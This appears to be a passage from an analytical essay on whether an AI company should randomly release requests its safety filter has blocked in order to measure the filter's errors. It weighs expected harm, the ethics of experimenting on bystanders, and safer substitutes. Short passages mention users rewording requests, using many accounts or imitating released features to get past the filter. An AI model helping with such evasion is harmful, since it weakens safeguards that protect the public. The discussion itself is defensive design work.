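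Grant and Leslie count some mistakes as worse than others, and their method's losses still grow at roughly √T. But in their fraud example, tasting means investigating a payment, which can stop the fraud, whereas releasing a blocked request lets the harm through. Their results therefore apply better to deciding which blocked requests people should read than to deciding which to release.

Some harm also can't be undone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try everything and rely on every mistake being recoverable. Plaut and his colleagues instead calculate the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by multiplying the chances of avoiding it at each step. If each release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a company that releases 2,500 requests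 a month for five years has about a 14% chance of causing at least one.

A learner can ask a mentor what to do instead of experimenting. In general, it must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The result improves under two assumptions: advice about one case is nearly as good for similar cases, and the mentor follows a policy simple enough to learn. Over a long enough period, the learner then does nearly as well as the mentor and rarely has to ask. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) develops the same idea, with a learner that acts alone in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

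A company could use biosecurity experts as mentors for its filter. This would avoid experimenting on the public, but the experts would provide policy labels rather than outcomes.

### What a release costs

The expected harm from random release is

expected harm = H × p × L,

where H is the number of blocked items that would do harm, p is the release probability and L is the loss from each harmful item. The table applies this to three kinds of content. All the numbers are hypothetical, and a harmless item is worth $1 to the person who receives it.

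| | Spam | Self-harm advice | Weapons assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items blocked per month | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmful items among them | 40,000 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Loss per harmful item | $0.10 | $1 million | $10 billion |
| Expected harm from releasing 5% | $200 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Harmful share at which release breaks even | 91% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| Releases needed to show the share is lower | About 60 | 3 million | 30 billion |
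| Time needed at 2,500 releases a month | Under a day | 100 years | 1 million years |

For spam, the experiment carries little risk, and it would show within a day that about 80% of the blocked messages are spam. This is below the break-even share, so people would be better off receiving all the blocked messages than none.

For weapons assistance, 0.01 means that one blocked request every 100 months would lead to an attack if released. Releasing 5% of blocked requests then has a one-in-2,000 chance each month of causing a $10 billion loss, or about a 6% chance over ten years. The company should stop blocking these requests only if it can show that fewer than one in 10 billion would lead to an attack. Showing this would take 30 billion releases without an attack, by the rule of three.

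No result the company could realistically get would change its decision. A few years without an attack would be far too little evidence for removing the block, and an attack would only confirm that the block was needed. Even if each harmless answer were worth $1,000 to a biologist, the experiment would take 1,000 years, and ten times as long if the company would hear about only one attack in ten. The company may still find that parts of the category, such as elementary biology, are safe to allow, but it can learn this by reading the requests instead of running the experiment.

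The release probability for weapons assistance should therefore be zero. Without any releases there is no overlap, meaning no released cases to compare with the blocked ones, so the worst-case bounds on the share of blocks that prevented harm are 0 and 100%. Narrower estimates have to come from outside evidence, such as investigations of past attacks, expert judgment, or tests of whether a model's help lets volunteers complete harmless laboratory tasks that they otherwise couldn't.

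Self-harm advice is a harder case. With the numbers in the table, a 5% release would injure an average of 2.5 people a month, and the company would find that it was right to block the category as a whole. But the formula leaves out any harm from blocking. A refusal could also hurt someone who was asking for help and had nobody else to ask. If refusals seriously injured 50 of the same 50,000 people, releasing some of the requests would add no net harm, and the experiment would resemble a medical trial of two treatments that doctors believe are equally good. The company would need evidence that refusals do this much harm before it began the experiment.

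### Objections to experimenting on the public

A company could ask users to agree to an experiment in its terms of service, but it can't get consent from the people an attacker might hurt. Medical research has the same problem with infections that may spread beyond a study. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* reports that current American rules set no specific limit on risks to people outside a study and don't require their consent. It cites Holly Fernandez Lynch's point that this is hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of participants and bystanders. According to *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, some writers question whether researchers should consider outsiders at all, since the rules don't mention them, while others argue that the ordinary duty to avoid causing harm applies to everyone.

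*Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* explains that researchers who deliberately infect volunteers can cut the risk to outsiders to near zero by isolating the volunteers until they stop being contagious. An AI company can't isolate an answer after a user has read it, so it can reduce the risk only by choosing what to release.

One reply is that every threshold already exposes outsiders to some risk without asking them. A company that loosens its filter releases all the newly allowed requests, while a company that runs a random test releases perhaps 5% of them and can stop if something goes wrong. This is a good argument for testing a change that the company would otherwise make for everyone, but it doesn't justify releasing requests that the company never intends to allow.

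Random release also exposes the company to legal risk. If a released answer leads to an injury, the log will show that the company's own filter flagged the request and that the company released the answer at random anyway. The company would then struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. Written limits, outside review and a record of excluded categories would help it show that it took care, though they might not protect it from liability. Distributing some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is a crime in most countries whatever the purpose, so the release probability for that content has to be zero.

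Outside review would also address a wider concern about technology companies. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that they constantly experiment on people through social media and generative AI, without the institutional checks that medicine adopted after its own abuses. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, raises similar questions about systems that run experiments automatically. A review board for random release could approve the categories and probabilities in advance and have the authority to stop the test.

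Users may also repeat a blocked request until it passes. The company can again address this by making a single random draw for each account and request and storing the result. It also has to treat rewordings as the same request, for example by making one draw for everything an account asks about a topic. If each draw has a 5% chance of release, someone with ten accounts would still have a 40% chance of at least one release. The company could limit releases to accounts with a long history, but its estimates would then apply only to those accounts.

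Even with fixed draws, people who know about the experiment may change what they write. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, 2023) studies decisions in which people can alter the information they provide to get a better result, and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. A safety filter that releases requests with certain features gives attackers a reason to imitate those features.

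### Safer substitutes

A company can reduce the harm by releasing only blocked requests that score just above the threshold. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) develops this approach for lending. The lender accepts everyone above its threshold, accepts a random share of applicants in a band below it, and rejects everyone below the band. The random share shrinks over time.

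The lender sets the band from its current estimate of unqualified applicants' scores. Suppose it thinks that 80% of them score below the threshold, and it tracks the score that 60% fall below. The band then extends from the threshold down to the score that 40% fall below, which puts the tracked score in the middle. If more than half of the unqualified applicants the lender accepts from the band score above the tracked score, it moves its estimate up and recalculates the threshold and the band.

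Yang and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true values, while those of a lender that never explores remain wrong. But they assume that each group's scores have a single peak and that the lender has only one number to learn about each group. Under those assumptions, the lender can estimate the rest of the curve from the band alone. A filter's scores may have several peaks, with hospital questions around 65 and laboratory questions around 90. Releasing requests that score between 60 and 70 would then provide no information about the laboratory questions.

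Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculate how much information a narrow band provides. They consider a company that ranks its customers, gives a reward to the top half, and wants to know how the reward's effect varies with rank. Instead of using a sharp cut-off, the company can decide at random for a share Δ of customers in the middle. If outcomes follow a straight line in each group, the efficiency compared with a sharp cut-off is

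1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²).

Randomizing for everyone has an efficiency of 4 relative to a sharp cut-off, meaning the cut-off needs four times as many customers for the same precision. Randomizing for only the middle half gives 2.31, and for only the middle tenth, 1.06. Randomizing for the middle tenth shows directly what happens to the people in it, but makes estimates for everyone else only slightly more precise. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) credits Owen and Varian with showing that, for any given short-term gain, no other design in their setting gives better estimates.

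The company could also choose which requests to release by uncertainty instead of by score. Grant and Leslie use Thompson sampling, in which the learner picks a model at random from those that fit the data reasonably well, then acts as if it were correct. If plausible models give different predictions for hospital questions, the filter will sometimes release them. As labels accumulate, the predictions become more similar and the filter experiments less often. The company would still have to override the method for weapons assistance, because uncertainty about a catastrophic request isn't a good reason to release it.

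Releasing a less capable model's answer is a less risky test than a full release. Yang and colleagues call such options intermediate actions. For example, a bank might offer a small loan to someone it has refused a large one, and an employer might offer an internship. The result is only a rough guide, since a person might repay a small loan and default on a large one. Yang and colleagues find that a lender corrects its estimates more slowly this way, but at a lower cost under certain conditions.

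When a filter falls back to a weaker model, the user's follow-up questions would be the rough label. They are evidence of intent, as they are after a full release, but they don't show what the user would have done with the stronger model's answer. The weaker model also has to be safer than the original. It plausibly is for weapons assistance, where the danger depends on the model's expertise, but a weak model can encourage self-harm as easily as a strong one.

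Unlike the public, vetted users can agree to report what they did with the answers, although the company can learn little about attackers from their requests. A laboratory might report that an answer saved two days of work or that a textbook would have been just as good. The company could then replace the assumed $1 value of a harmless answer with a measured value for professionals, and use it to decide how many wrongful blocks a rule justifies.

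Delayed delivery gives people time to check an answer before the user receives it. The company could hold a random sample of blocked requests for two days, generate the answers in a closed system, and have reviewers cancel any that look dangerous. If the reviewers caught 90% of the harmful answers, the expected harm would fall by 90%. The company could also choose which requests in the batch to test first, as in self-directed apple tasting. But the nurse may have cleaned the bedding before the answer arrives. The company also would not learn the outcomes of the answers that reviewers cancelled.

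Finally, the company can cap the number of releases in each category, with a cap of zero for the most dangerous. Suppose it releases 5% of the 50,000 spam messages it blocks in an ordinary month, and then an attack adds 100,000 more. Without a cap, releases would rise from 2,500 to 7,500. A cap of 2,500 would limit the damage, but if the company reached the cap on the tenth day, later messages would have no chance of release. It could avoid this by lowering the release probability as it approached the cap and recording each new probability to use in the weights. It might also stop releasing content from a category after the first known harm. This is sensible, but it makes the estimated rate of harm too high on average, because the company stops counting just after a harmful case.
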